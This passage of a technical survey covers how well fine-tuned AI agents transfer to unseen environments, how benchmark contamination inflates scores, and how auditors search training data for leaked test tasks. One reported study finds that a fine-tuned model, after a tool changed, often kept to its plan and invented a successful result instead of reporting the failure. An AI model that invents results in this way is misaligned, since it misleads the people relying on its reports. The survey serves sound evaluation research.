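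Most of these losses are better described as forgetting than as failed transfer, because the supervised stage had already trained the model on ALFWorld, WebShop and SciWorld. Only Sokoban was new. Without the supervised stage, the Sokoban score hardly changed, going from 12.5% to 14.0% after ALFWorld training and to 12.8% after WebShop training. With the supervised stage, it fell from 14.1% to between 9% and 12%. Supervised training seems to have protected scores in the environments it covered and left the others more prone to losses. An environment therefore counts as unseen only if every stage of fine-tuning left it out.

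Such losses have the opposite effect to contamination: fine-tuning meant to elicit a model's capability makes the evaluator underestimate it. An evaluator who fine-tuned in ALFWorld and tested in SciWorld would report 10% for a model that scored 18% before fine-tuning. If the evaluator also ran the untuned model on the same test, the higher of the two scores is the better estimate of what the model can do.

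Liu and colleagues also recovered much of the loss by adding irrelevant text to what the agent reads during training, such as a description of a monitor in an ALFWorld room that displays a shopping page. When the agent trained in WebShop, the added text raised its average score in the other three environments from 13.3% to 17.7%, close to the 18.0% it scored before reinforcement learning.

### Which changes do the damage

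A new environment changes many things at once. Lv and colleagues, who ran the experiment with a forbidden tool described earlier, made these changes separately in their sandbox of map queries and calculations. They changed the user's wording, the tools, the tools' replies, or the whole subject matter, and kept every test variation out of the 6,050 training examples.

Small changes to tools and their replies sharply reduced the model's accuracy after supervised fine-tuning. In one test, a tool returned a notice that it was obsolete, along with the name of its replacement. The tuned model's accuracy was 45 points lower than in the ordinary setting, compared with a drop of 8.5 points for the untuned model. The tuned model often continued with its original plan and invented a successful result. In another test, the documentation reversed which of two tools depended on the other, and the tuned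 model's accuracy fell 28 points, while the untuned model's again fell 8.5. When a fatal error made the task impossible, the tuned model reported this 0.2% of the time, compared with 12% for the untuned model.

Changing the subject completely, from looking up addresses to registering patients, reduced accuracy less. The supervised model kept 72% of its accuracy and the model trained by reinforcement learning kept 96%. The new tasks looked different but needed the same steps in the same order. So a familiar website with one changed reply may be a much harder test than a new website with a familiar checkout process. Evaluators who want to hold out tools should therefore change the tools' behavior as well as their names.

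Lv and colleagues then mixed disturbed trajectories into the supervised training data until these made up 30% of the data. The drop caused by the redirected tool shrank from 45 points to 5, and refusals of impossible tasks rose from 0.2% to 99.6%. This is useful elicitation, and the disturbances were generated automatically, without knowledge of the test's variations. If an evaluator had copied the disturbances from the test, the test of new tools would have become another item split.

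### Cases where more of the gain travelled

Some recent work on much larger models shows more transfer. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's training of GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model with 106 billion parameters. One stage used reinforcement learning on about 2,000 tasks from a collection of synthetic environments, each with its own database and about 35 tools that read or change it. The model's score rose by 7.8 points to 42.8% on MCP-Atlas, whose tasks span 36 real tool servers, and by 9.8 points to 83.8% on Tau2-Retail, in which the agent serves a simulated shop customer.

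MCP-Atlas is better evidence than Tau2-Retail, which may not have been entirely unseen because an earlier fine-tuning stage had included a public dataset called AReaL-tau2-data. Chang and colleagues don't state how many points the model gained on new tasks in the synthetic environments, so we can't calculate what share of the gain transferred. A later stage of the same project included a small test of changed tools, in which the model learned web research with one search service and was tested with another. It still gained 3.0 to 5.4 points on three sets of hard questions.

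In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) at the data company Surge AI fine-tuned Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 office tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, files and browsers. On 40 held-out tasks from the same collection, the model went from solving four to solving eleven, a gain of 17.5 percentage points. On five outside benchmarks, the gains ranged from 2.8 to 9.6 points and averaged 5.4, nearly a third of the gain on the held-out tasks. Two of the five were software benchmarks, although the training tasks included no software engineering.

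The largest gain outside the training environment was on Toolathlon, but the training collection had borrowed some tool servers and command formats from that benchmark. Without Toolathlon, the average gain falls to about 4.4 points. Mehta and colleagues ran the full training only once and give no error bars, so the direction of these results is more certain than their size. They treat their own 40 held-out tasks as a check that the training worked, and argue that a test inside the training environment cannot by itself establish transfer.

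Mehta and colleagues also examined how the agent's behaviour had changed. Across 731 pairs of runs on SWE-Bench Pro, the share that included a formal software test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, and the average number of lines added fell from 416 to 112. Those habits are useful in almost any repository. Part of the improvement may come simply from learning to use tools and finish normally, because the training reward gave unsuccessful attempts some credit for doing so. They did not run a version without that credit.

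Elicitation is supposed to bring out behaviors like checking one's work and finishing the task, and here a model learned to do more of both from tasks outside the benchmarks used to test it. An evaluator might therefore get much of the benefit of fine-tuning from unrelated environments, without using the test's repositories or websites. The gain is smaller, however, so the score may still fall short of what the model could do.

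How much the test tasks differ from the training tasks matters even when the setting stays broadly the same. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) trained a model in generated puzzle environments whose rules the agent must discover by experiment. The model improved by an average of 0.56 on new tasks from the trained families and 0.63 on unseen families of the same general kind. It improved by only 0.24 on families with a different decision structure and 0.16 on families that limited experimenting. In this case, holding out whole families reduced the gain only when those families were of a different kind.

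*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) found the most even transfer, but in predicting an environment's responses rather than completing tasks. Its model learned to predict how a computer terminal would respond to commands, and improved by 14.2 points at that and by 5.0 to 11.8 points at predicting the responses of code repositories, search engines and tool servers. Such predictions probably help an agent.

### Training on many environments at once

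In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on hundreds of environments prevents a model from overfitting to one. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 10, 100 or 526 of the synthetic environments that the Amazon team later adapted, then tested it on three outside benchmarks. Training on 10 environments made the model much worse than before, training on 100 made it substantially better, and training on 526 improved it further. With 526 environments, an 8-billion-parameter model gained 12.1 points on BFCLv3 (which tests calling software functions), 7.0 on τ²-bench (the customer-service benchmark that includes Tau2-Retail) and 4.5 on MCP-Universe (which uses real tool servers).

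The gains were largest on easy tasks. On BFCLv3, tasks that need few tool calls improved by 26.7 points, while tasks that need many, which safety evaluators mostly care about, improved by 1.1.

Other projects also suggest that training in more environments helps agents perform in new ones. In *Agent-World* (2026), the average score over four outside test domains rose from 18.4% to 38.5% as the number of training environments went from zero to about 2,000. Its method also uses 40,000 trajectories from a stronger model, which may explain part of the gain. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, lists further studies in which performance grew with the number of environments, and concludes that whether adding more helps depends on their diversity. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that adding tasks inside one environment does not,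 in general, prepare an agent for others.

The training method also affects how much agents improve in a new environment. In *SEAL* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning on one set of tools raised the average score on unseen tools by about one point. A version that gave the agent cues about its typical mistakes during training, but not during the test, raised it two to four times as much.

These results don't show whether mixed training narrows the gap between familiar and unfamiliar environments, because most of the papers report scores only for the unfamiliar ones. Xi and colleagues trained one model on all five of their environments together and got strong results on each, but had none left for testing transfer. They also trained on two environments in succession, leaving three unseen, and the results depended on the pair. Training on WebShop and then any second environment raised the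 TextCraft score to 10 to 16 points above the untrained model's, compared with 7 points after WebShop alone. But training on BabyAI after TextCraft cut the WebShop score from 38.3% to 23.0%. The order also mattered, as BabyAI followed by SearchQA gave a TextCraft score almost 16 points higher than the reverse.

Developers of large models disagree about how broad the training mixture needs to be. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) states that reinforcement learning on more than 100,000 coding tasks also improved other kinds of agent work. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), reinforcement learning on only code and search did not improve a model's results on three tool-use benchmarks, while training on varied synthetic tasks substantially improved all three.

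A broad training mixture also makes it harder to confirm that a test environment is new. Wang and colleagues compared their 8B model with one from EnvScaler, a project that generates its environments from existing sets of tasks. Training raised the EnvScaler model's score on τ²-bench from 26.4% to 39.4% but lowered its score on BFCLv3 from 53.8% to 36.8%. Wang and colleagues suspect, but have not shown, that the existing tasks overlap with τ²-bench. When a model improves on one outside benchmark but gets worse on others, an auditor should check the training data.

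### Older benchmarks with built-in splits

Benchmark designers were separating training websites, tools and applications from test ones before most of these experiments. Mind2Web, which Deng and colleagues published in 2023, has three test sets: new tasks on websites seen in training, new websites, and new categories of website. Their fine-tuned model got 52% of individual steps right on the first, 39% on the second and 40% on the third. But the score of GPT-4, which they only prompted, also fell, from 36% to 30% to 26%, so some of the fine-tuned model's drop must come from harder pages rather than unfamiliarity.

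AppWorld, by Trivedi and colleagues (2024), shows the same problem more clearly. It simulates nine everyday applications, such as email and shopping, and the tasks in its harder test set require applications that do not appear in the training tasks. GPT-4o solved about 49% of the normal test tasks and 30% of the harder ones. Nobody had fine-tuned it on any of the applications, so the 19-point drop reflects only the difference in difficulty.

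In ToolLLM (2023), Qin and colleagues fine-tuned a model on instructions for thousands of real web services, then tested it with unseen services and unseen categories of service. The model did about as well with those as with familiar ones, perhaps because it had trained on so many services that new ones were not very different.

ALFWorld's official test keeps the command format of the training tasks, and later work found that agents relied on it. *AgentRefine* (2025) describes a model tuned on ALFWorld data that failed when the researchers merely reordered the descriptions of the available actions. *AgentRM* (2025) reports that the success rates of two tuned agents fell by an average of 25.6 and 30.3 points across five changes to the actions listed in the instructions. Researchers now tend to measure transfer on whole unseen benchmarks from other developers.

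### Small models and simple worlds

The best-controlled of these experiments used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than those a regulator would worry about. *State2State* (2026), which reports promising transfer between ALFWorld and SciWorld, lists the small size of its own 4B and 8B models as a limitation. The environments are also simple. Xi and colleagues allowed at most 20 turns in their tests, while successful runs on Mehta and colleagues' office tasks typically took 30 to 40 tool calls.

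Even a small change in model size can determine whether training in one environment helps or hurts performance in another. In six of the 20 combinations in which Xi and colleagues tested a model outside its training environment, training helped one of the 3B and 7B models and hurt the other. An evaluator therefore can't apply a correction factor from these tables to a frontier model and has to measure the gap on that model.

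The closest evidence at frontier scale comes from *ICLWorld* (2026), which did not involve fine-tuning. Agents watched or read a demonstration and then had to apply its rule. When 37 computer tasks were moved to a counterpart application with a different layout and menus, frontier agents stayed within three points of their score in the original application. Weaker agents had more trouble with a much smaller change. After a video demonstration, they succeeded 84.6% of the time when the situation was identical, but 46.2% when only the details of the task differed. Frontier models may thus cope better with new software than the small models did, but learning from a demonstration does not change the weights, and the small models got worse in other environments because their weights had changed.

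## Experiments that put near-duplicates of test tasks into training

In the environment experiments, training and test tasks came from different software environments, and most of the gain did not transfer. Other researchers create overlap deliberately by adding copies or reworded versions of some of a benchmark's items to a model's training data, then measuring how much the score rises on those items and on the rest. Because they know exactly which items they added, they can quantify the effect of the overlap.

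### Duplicates of half a benchmark

The most useful of these experiments for anyone planning a split comes from Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They used Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model with public training data, and three benchmarks: MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories; ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles; and MBPP, a set of short Python problems. For each benchmark they did the following:

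1. They divided the items at random into two halves.
2. They made training items from one half. Some were exact copies and others were semantic duplicates, such as a MuSR story rewritten around much the same logic.
3. They had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, write out the reasoning for each item, and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the results.
4. They tested the tuned model on the original items of both halves, and on a control benchmark meant to test a related skill.

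They also fine-tuned on "similar text", the non-duplicate items in Olmo 3's own training data that were closest in meaning to the benchmark's items by an automatic measure. The table gives scores in percent, with a single benchmark score where neither half of the benchmark had duplicates in training.

| Benchmark (control) | Fine-tuned on | Duplicated half | Other half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
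| MuSR (TrueDetective) | Nothing | | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 85.7 to 87.5 | 86.0 to 87.9 | 28.3 to 29.8 |
| | Similar text | | 65.3 to 68.6 | 25.1 to 26.7 |
| ZebraLogic (ARC-Challenge) | Nothing | | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 28.0 to 39.2 | 28.4 to 36.8 | 49.3 to 50.7 |
| | Similar text | | 22.9 | |
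| MBPP (HumanEval) | Nothing | | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| | Similar text | | 48.8 | 53.1 |

On MuSR, training on duplicates of 125 items, whether exact or reworded, raised scores on both halves by about 20 points, while the control score stayed flat. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalisation, meaning that scores improve on other items in the same benchmark but not on related benchmarks.

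Results on the other two benchmarks are less clear. Training on exact copies of half the ZebraLogic puzzles raised the score on that half by 11.5 points and on the other half by 6.5. Semantic duplicates barely helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered both scores by almost 9 points. Olmo 3's original training data already contained about half of the ZebraLogic test, so many of the "unseen" puzzles were not new to the model. On MBPP, exact copies mostly helped with the copied problems. Semantic duplicates raised the score on one half by 8.7 points and on the other by 7.2, but each half has only 210 problems, so a 7-point gain could be due to chance.

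Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a lower, more realistic share of duplicates. They searched Olmo 3's training data and estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 examples were semantic duplicates of any given MBPP problem. They applied that rate to MuSR by building a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples that included four reworked versions of each of 125 items. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 items than the same models trained on clean data. This result is less firm for Olmo 3 than for the two Qwen models. Olmo 3 showed no difference on those items after five passes, and part of the difference after ten arose because the model trained on clean data got worse between the fifth and tenth passes.

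This rate is natural for easy Python exercises, which have many near-duplicates, but the same search found no duplicates of MuSR. Because all 125 items had duplicates in the fine-tuning set at once, duplicates made up 5% of it. The result is best read as showing the effect of fine-tuning when 5% of the data closely matches half of the test.

Similar text produced no comparable gain, which suggests that shared solutions, rather than shared topics, inflate the score. The comparison is weaker than it looks for MuSR, because the closest text in the corpus was still far from the test items and a manual review found nothing resembling a MuSR problem. ZebraLogic is a fairer test because most of its close matches were easy puzzles of the same type. Training on them lowered the score by 14 points.

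The control benchmarks are also weak. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so the test may be too hard to show an improvement. ARC-Challenge, the control for ZebraLogic, is a poor match because it consists of science questions. HumanEval is a good match for MBPP, but training on semantic duplicates raised the HumanEval score by 11.7 points, more than it raised the MBPP score, so it seems to have improved the model's Python in general. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged control score is only weak evidence against transfer, and they recommend choosing controls on which the model scores well above chance. Their evidence that gains spread within a benchmark is much stronger than their evidence that gains don't spread to other benchmarks.

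### What a random split would report

An evaluator who splits a benchmark at random and fine-tunes on one half is in effect repeating the MuSR experiment, in which the score on the held-out half rose from 66% to 87%. The result would look normal even under a common contamination check, which compares scores on items the model trained on with scores on items it didn't. In the MuSR experiment these were 87.9% and 87.3%, a difference of only 0.6 points, although fine-tuning had added 21. Like the 60% in the earlier 120-task example, the 87% is accurate for this benchmark but a poor guide to general ability.

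The gain seems to spread further when a benchmark's items are more alike. In *When Benchmarks Leak*, Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026) fine-tuned three models on general instructions mixed with benchmark items, each repeated three times, and compared them with models that had the same amount of training without the leak. Accuracy on items that had not leaked rose by 31 to 59 points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, but by only 7 to 12 points on MMLU, which covers dozens of academic and professional subjects. The likely reason is that the tempting answer to a TruthfulQA question is usually the popular mistake, so training on some questions helps with the others, whereas training on a law question in MMLU helps little with a chemistry question. Because TruthfulQA behaves like a single task family and MMLU like many, a random split inflates the held-out score far more on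 TruthfulQA.

Even training on the test items themselves doesn't always produce a suspicious score. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 53.3% on six benchmarks after training on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of each entire benchmark. The same model averaged 42.5% after training on 15,000 clean examples and 61.2% after training on 1.2 million. Someone who saw only the score could mistake the contaminated model for one with somewhat better training data.

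### Leaks from before the fine-tuning

Even clean fine-tuning data interacts with any test data leaked into the base model's original training data. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied this by training dozens of small models from scratch, with 34 million to 344 million parameters. The training text included between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems. Up to 10 copies made little difference to the score. At around 100 copies, about 2% of the largest model's training text, scores jumped to the maximum. But when the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, scores fell back to nearly zero.

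On MuSR, by contrast, semantic duplicates helped as much as exact copies, probably because Olmo 3 already solved two-thirds of the benchmark and could learn a method from the duplicates. The models in the dose study could solve almost no MATH problems without the leak, so they could do little except memorise. The thresholds of 10 and 100 copies therefore can't be assumed to hold for larger models.

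Schaeffer and colleagues then fine-tuned their models on MATH's separate training problems and measured the test loss, which is lower when a model assigns more probability to the reference solutions. Fine-tuning lowered the loss in models with fewer than 10 copies, including none, had no effect at 10 copies, and raised the loss above 10. It also usually lowered the loss on altered problems that no model had seen. The models were apparently learning some mathematics while forgetting memorised solutions, and the forgetting had the larger effect when contamination was heavy. The models were tiny, and loss does not directly measure how many problems a model solves. Still, a drop in performance after fine-tuning may indicate that test problems leaked into the base model's training data, rather than poor elicitation.

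The effect of a smaller dose of test items can disappear from a model's scores during further training and reappear after fine-tuning. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued training four models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, on 25 billion tokens (word fragments) of text. Near the start, they inserted five copies of the test items from MBPP and from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. By the end, the contaminated models scored about the same as clean ones. They then fine-tuned both groups in the same way on the benchmarks' own training sets, which contained no test items, and the contaminated models scored 2 to 4 points higher than the clean ones in nearly every case.

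After supervised fine-tuning, that advantage appeared only on the leaked benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, a smaller advantage also appeared on similar benchmarks that had not leaked, so some of what the models had learned generalized. The gaps are small, and the error bars leave out variation between training runs. But a contamination check only before fine-tuning would have missed them, so an auditor should test again afterwards.

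### Training on the test task

A model can also be well prepared for a test without having seen any of it. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, use "training on the test task" for any practice that draws on knowledge of a test when choosing training data. A developer might add question-and-answer examples to the original training text, or choose the mixture of text that gives the best benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but show that it distorts comparisons between models.

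They collected the MMLU and GSM8K scores of 56 base models and fitted this equation to them:

A = α · max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + ε

A is the model's accuracy, C is the computing power used to train it, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. Scores begin to rise above guessing at cₑ, α is how steeply they rise after that, and ε is noise. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal computing power. θ was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

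Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same task data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage fell to half a point on each benchmark. As a check, they recreated the effect by fine-tuning only some of the older models on this data, which put those models 9 points ahead of the other older models on MMLU and 22 points ahead on GSM8K. Training all the models further on the same data removed the difference again.

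Leaked answers don't seem to explain the newer models' lead. On two other benchmarks, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant advantage when the researchers scored each answer by the probability the model assigned to it. When they presented the same questions as lettered multiple choice, newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so the newer models were probably better at the multiple-choice format itself.

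### Giving every model the same training

The remedy, now called train-before-test, gives every model in a comparison the same task training before the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare it to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and it became a normal way to prepare.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried this on 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks. They measured how closely the benchmarks' model rankings agreed using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Average agreement rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks on average ordered 88% of model pairs the same way, up from 76%. Agreement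 improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

The method may look somewhat better than it is because Zhang and colleagues dropped six benchmarks that showed anomalies during fine-tuning, such as a lack of improvement in more than a fifth of the models. They also acknowledge that the method is expensive, that many benchmarks no longer come with training data, and that some companies don't easily allow outsiders to fine-tune their models. For agents, *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) also objects that fine-tuning changes the model being evaluated, and adapts the scaffold to the untuned model instead.

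Giving models the same training also doesn't reliably cancel out the effect of leaked answers. Kocyigit and Yildirim trained their clean and contaminated models identically on the benchmark's own training set, which is effectively train-before-test, and the gap between the models widened.

Another objection is that the result depends on which training set the evaluator chooses. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four public datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a 500-problem version of MATH, varied by over 16 points depending on the dataset. Models could keep the same ranking if their scores all shifted by a similar amount, but whether a model met a fixed threshold would depend on the dataset.

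Wang and Heckel's alternative needs no separate training set. It uses reinforcement learning in two stages:

1. The model practises on a single example with a known answer, which teaches it the format.
2. It then practises on the test questions without their answers. It attempts each question many times, and training rewards the attempts that match the most common answer.

With this method, the choice of the single example changed the MATH500 score by less than a point. Before the extra training, versions of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that developers had fine-tuned for reasoning scored an average of 27 points higher than the original. Afterwards the gap almost disappeared, although a version trained on a stronger model's output kept some of its advantage. In one comparison, the method used 6.6 times the resources of an ordinary test, while supervised train-before-test used 32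 times.

A regulator would have reason to hesitate over the method because it trains the model on the test's own questions. Wang and Heckel checked for overfitting by training on half of MATH500 and testing on the other half, and scores on the two halves were almost identical. But after Olmo 3 trained on copies of half of MuSR, its scores on the two halves were also almost identical, so similar scores on random halves can't rule out a gain specific to the benchmark. The method also doesn't suit most agent tests yet. Wang and Heckel say it isn't suitable for writing code, where the most common answer isn't a reliable sign of correctness, and they leave agent tasks to future work.

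### No planted agent trajectories so far

All of these experiments use questions, puzzles or short programs that a model handles in a single response. No published study appears to have planted duplicate agent trajectories in training data and measured how they affect an autonomy score. Papers on training agents, such as *SWE-Trail* (2026) and *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), check for overlap with their test tasks but don't add overlap on purpose.

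The closest design to putting near-duplicates of test tasks into training is *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from experience. It has 24 groups of business tasks, each with five training tasks and five test tasks in a shared environment. The test tasks combine rules that the training tasks introduce separately. Its designers warn that if a training task demonstrates the whole test procedure, any improvement may come from reusing a template. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) plants information during the test rather than in training. It gives an agent either a correct value or a matching incorrect one, and checks whether the score depends on the value being correct.

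Coding tests also provide indirect evidence. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the score of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open-weight model, fell from 83.8% on familiar tasks to 68.0% on slightly changed versions. But nobody outside the developer knows what the model trained on, and the changes may have made the tasks harder.

Memorising a whole agent run is probably difficult. Schaeffer and colleagues found that recall breaks down over long answers when sampling adds some randomness. In their largest model, trained on data containing 316 copies of the test, raising the randomness from zero to a common setting cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% at 400 tokens. Agent runs are often far longer, and the environment's outputs can vary. But an agent rarely needs to remember the whole run. The Django login repair depends on two lines of code,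 and the rest of the run is routine. The MuSR results suggest that a practised method may not depend on exact wording either.

In the missing experiment, researchers could fine-tune copies of one model on the same clean trajectories and add a fixed number of leaked runs to each copy's data. The leaked runs would be on the test tasks, on reworded versions, or on other tasks from the same templates, depending on the copy. Researchers would test every copy on the leaked tasks, on other tasks in those families and on families absent from training, and compare it with a copy trained only on clean data. If agents behave as Olmo 3 did on MuSR, scores would rise on every task in the leaked families, and only tests on the absent families would reveal that the leak had inflated them.

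## Searching agent training data for overlap with test tasks

An auditor who has the fine-tuning data can search it for leaked test tasks before anyone scores the agent. The search starts with fast comparisons that find copies and ends with slower ones that can detect a reworded task. Most published audits of agent data stop early and check only the task instructions, although a test task can appear in many other parts of a trajectory.

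### From exact copies to reworded tasks

A complete search has five steps:

1. Exact match. The auditor puts all texts into a standard form, with lower-case letters and uniform spacing, and looks for identical ones. Comparing hashes (short codes computed from the whole text) makes this fast, but changing one character changes the hash.
2. Word sequences. The auditor lists every run of n consecutive words in each text, usually with n = 13, and flags any pair of texts that share a run. If Gₙ(x) is the set of runs in text x, the pair x and y is flagged when Gₙ(x) ∩ Gₙ(y) is not empty.
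3. Jaccard similarity. This is the number of distinct words, or short runs of words, that occur in both texts, divided by the number that occur in either: J = |G(x) ∩ G(y)| / |G(x) ∪ G(y)|. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common.
4. Embedding search. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The auditor measures this with the cosine of the angle between two vectors, u·v / (|u||v|), and retrieves the closest training items for each test task.
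5. Judgement. A language model or a person reads the closest pairs in full and decides whether the training task is a near-duplicate or semantic duplicate of the test task.

Computing J for every pair is slow in a large collection, so auditors often estimate it with MinHash. A hash function gives each run of words a random-looking number, and the auditor keeps only the smallest number for each text. These two numbers match only if the run with the smallest number across both texts occurs in both. Each run is equally likely to be that one, so the probability of a match is J. With 128 hash functions, the share that produce a match estimates J with a standard error of √(J(1 − J)/128), or 3.5 percentage points when J is 0.8.

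The auditor can also use the 128 minima to avoid comparing every pair of texts. They can be split into 16 bands of eight, and the auditor can then compare only pairs in which all eight minima match in at least one band. A pair passes this filter with probability 1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁶, which is 95% when J is 0.8.

An invented test task reads: "Compress every log file larger than 10 MB in /var/log with gzip, then write their names to report.txt in alphabetical order." Splitting it at spaces and punctuation gives 23 words and 11 overlapping runs of 13 words. The table compares this task with three possible training tasks. The last reads: "The disk is filling up. Use gzip to shrink any log in /srv/logs over 10 MB and save a sorted list of them as done.txt."

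| Training task | Longest shared run | 13-word test | Jaccard similarity of words | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "10" changed to "20" | 16 words | Flagged | 0.91 | Duplicate |
| "with" changed to "using" | 11 words | Passed | 0.91 | Duplicate |
| Fully reworded | 2 words | Passed | 0.17 | Duplicate |

Changing "with" to "using" makes the sequence test miss the copy, because that word is the twelfth of 23 and so falls in every run of 13 words. Jaccard similarity still detects the copy. The fully reworded task and the original have 41 distinct words between them but share only seven, so the MinHash bands would flag the pair about once in 90,000 tries. A judge should flag the pair immediately, since the same short chain of commands solves both tasks once the paths are changed.

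Lowering the Jaccard threshold to 0.17 would not be a good remedy. In *TEV*, Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) compared 1,170 training tasks with those of Terminal-Bench, a widely used set of command-line tests. No training task shared eight consecutive words with a test task, yet word similarities reached 0.18, so a threshold of 0.17 would flag tasks without such overlap. An embedding search is much more likely to bring the reworded task to the judge.

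### How much the standard filters miss

Spiesberger and colleagues also carried out the most thorough search of this kind. They embedded all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its earlier training text, about 260 gigabytes altogether, which took two days on eight H100 chips. For each problem in MBPP and in CodeForces, a set of programming-contest problems, they had one of Google's Gemini models judge close matches from the training data. A stronger model then checked the pairs that the first model flagged.

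Every MBPP problem and 75.9% of the CodeForces problems had at least one semantic duplicate in the data. The 75.9% figure comes from checking the 100 closest matches in each of five datasets. The single closest match was a duplicate for only 28.4% of CodeForces problems.

Spiesberger and colleagues then ran standard filters on the confirmed duplicate pairs. The table shows the percentage that each filter would have removed.

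| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| 50-character match, as used for GPT-4 | 6.52 | 0.27 |
| 13-word sequences, as used for GPT-3 | 6.09 | 0.10 |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83 | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| MinHash at a threshold of 0.8, with 13-word sequences | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| All filters together, including two code-comparison tools for MBPP | 10.87 | 0.57 |

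The filters did badly because most duplicates shared little wording with the test problems. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the two problems had different descriptions but the same algorithm. For example, one MBPP problem is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string, and its duplicate is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. If each 0 is replaced with +1 and each 1 with −1, the second solution also solves the first problem. Other duplicates were in another programming language or posed a more general version of the test problem.

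The comparison may somewhat understate how well the filters work, because the Olmo team had already filtered its data, which would have removed some of the duplicates that such methods can catch. Even so, the results cast doubt on common practice. Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed the published procedures for nine models or model families, and every method that a developer named compared characters or words. The report on Gemini 2.5 mentioned a semantic method but gave no details.

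Exact matching is still worth doing. Spiesberger and colleagues found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data (the puzzles mentioned in the previous section). The model's ZebraLogic score had risen from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and they think the copies probably caused the increase. The Olmo team has since fixed the error. Outsiders could find the copies only because the team had published its data, so the finding is not evidence that Olmo 3 was more contaminated than closed models.

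### Where overlap can sit in a trajectory

That search covered ordinary text, questions and programs, but not reinforcement-learning environments. Agent runs are harder to search because the instruction is only a small part of the record. Suppose an agent is asked to update the documentation of a Django site. The agent prints the project's recent history, which includes the two-line login repair from the first section. The trajectory now contains the test task's solution, even though the instruction is unrelated to that task.

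An auditor therefore needs the whole test package, including the reference solution and the checker, and should compare it with each part of the training run:

| Part of the training run | What to compare it with | Common false match |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The test instruction | Standard rules about output files |
| Commands and tool calls | The reference solution and successful runs on the test | Listing files, running tests |
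| Tool outputs | The test's files, solution and checker | Error messages, library documentation |
| Files the agent created or changed | The reference solution and expected output | Licence text, generated code |
| Final state | The state that the test's checker accepts | Unchanged parts of a shared repository |

Replacing paths, names and numbers in action sequences with placeholders lets the auditor see when two runs took the same steps on different files. But nearly every coding agent lists files, opens one, edits it and runs the tests, so a match is informative only if the sequence is unusual. For final states, it helps to compare only what the agent changed.

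Jaccard similarity is a bad measure here because a trajectory is so much longer than a test task. If a test instruction has 100 distinct five-word runs and all of them occur in a trajectory with 20,000, the similarity is only 0.005. Containment, which is the number of shared runs divided by the number in the test instruction, is 1, correctly showing that the whole instruction is present. Embedding search has the same problem with length, since one vector for a 50-turn trajectory will hardly reflect any single turn. Embedding each turn or file separately works better.

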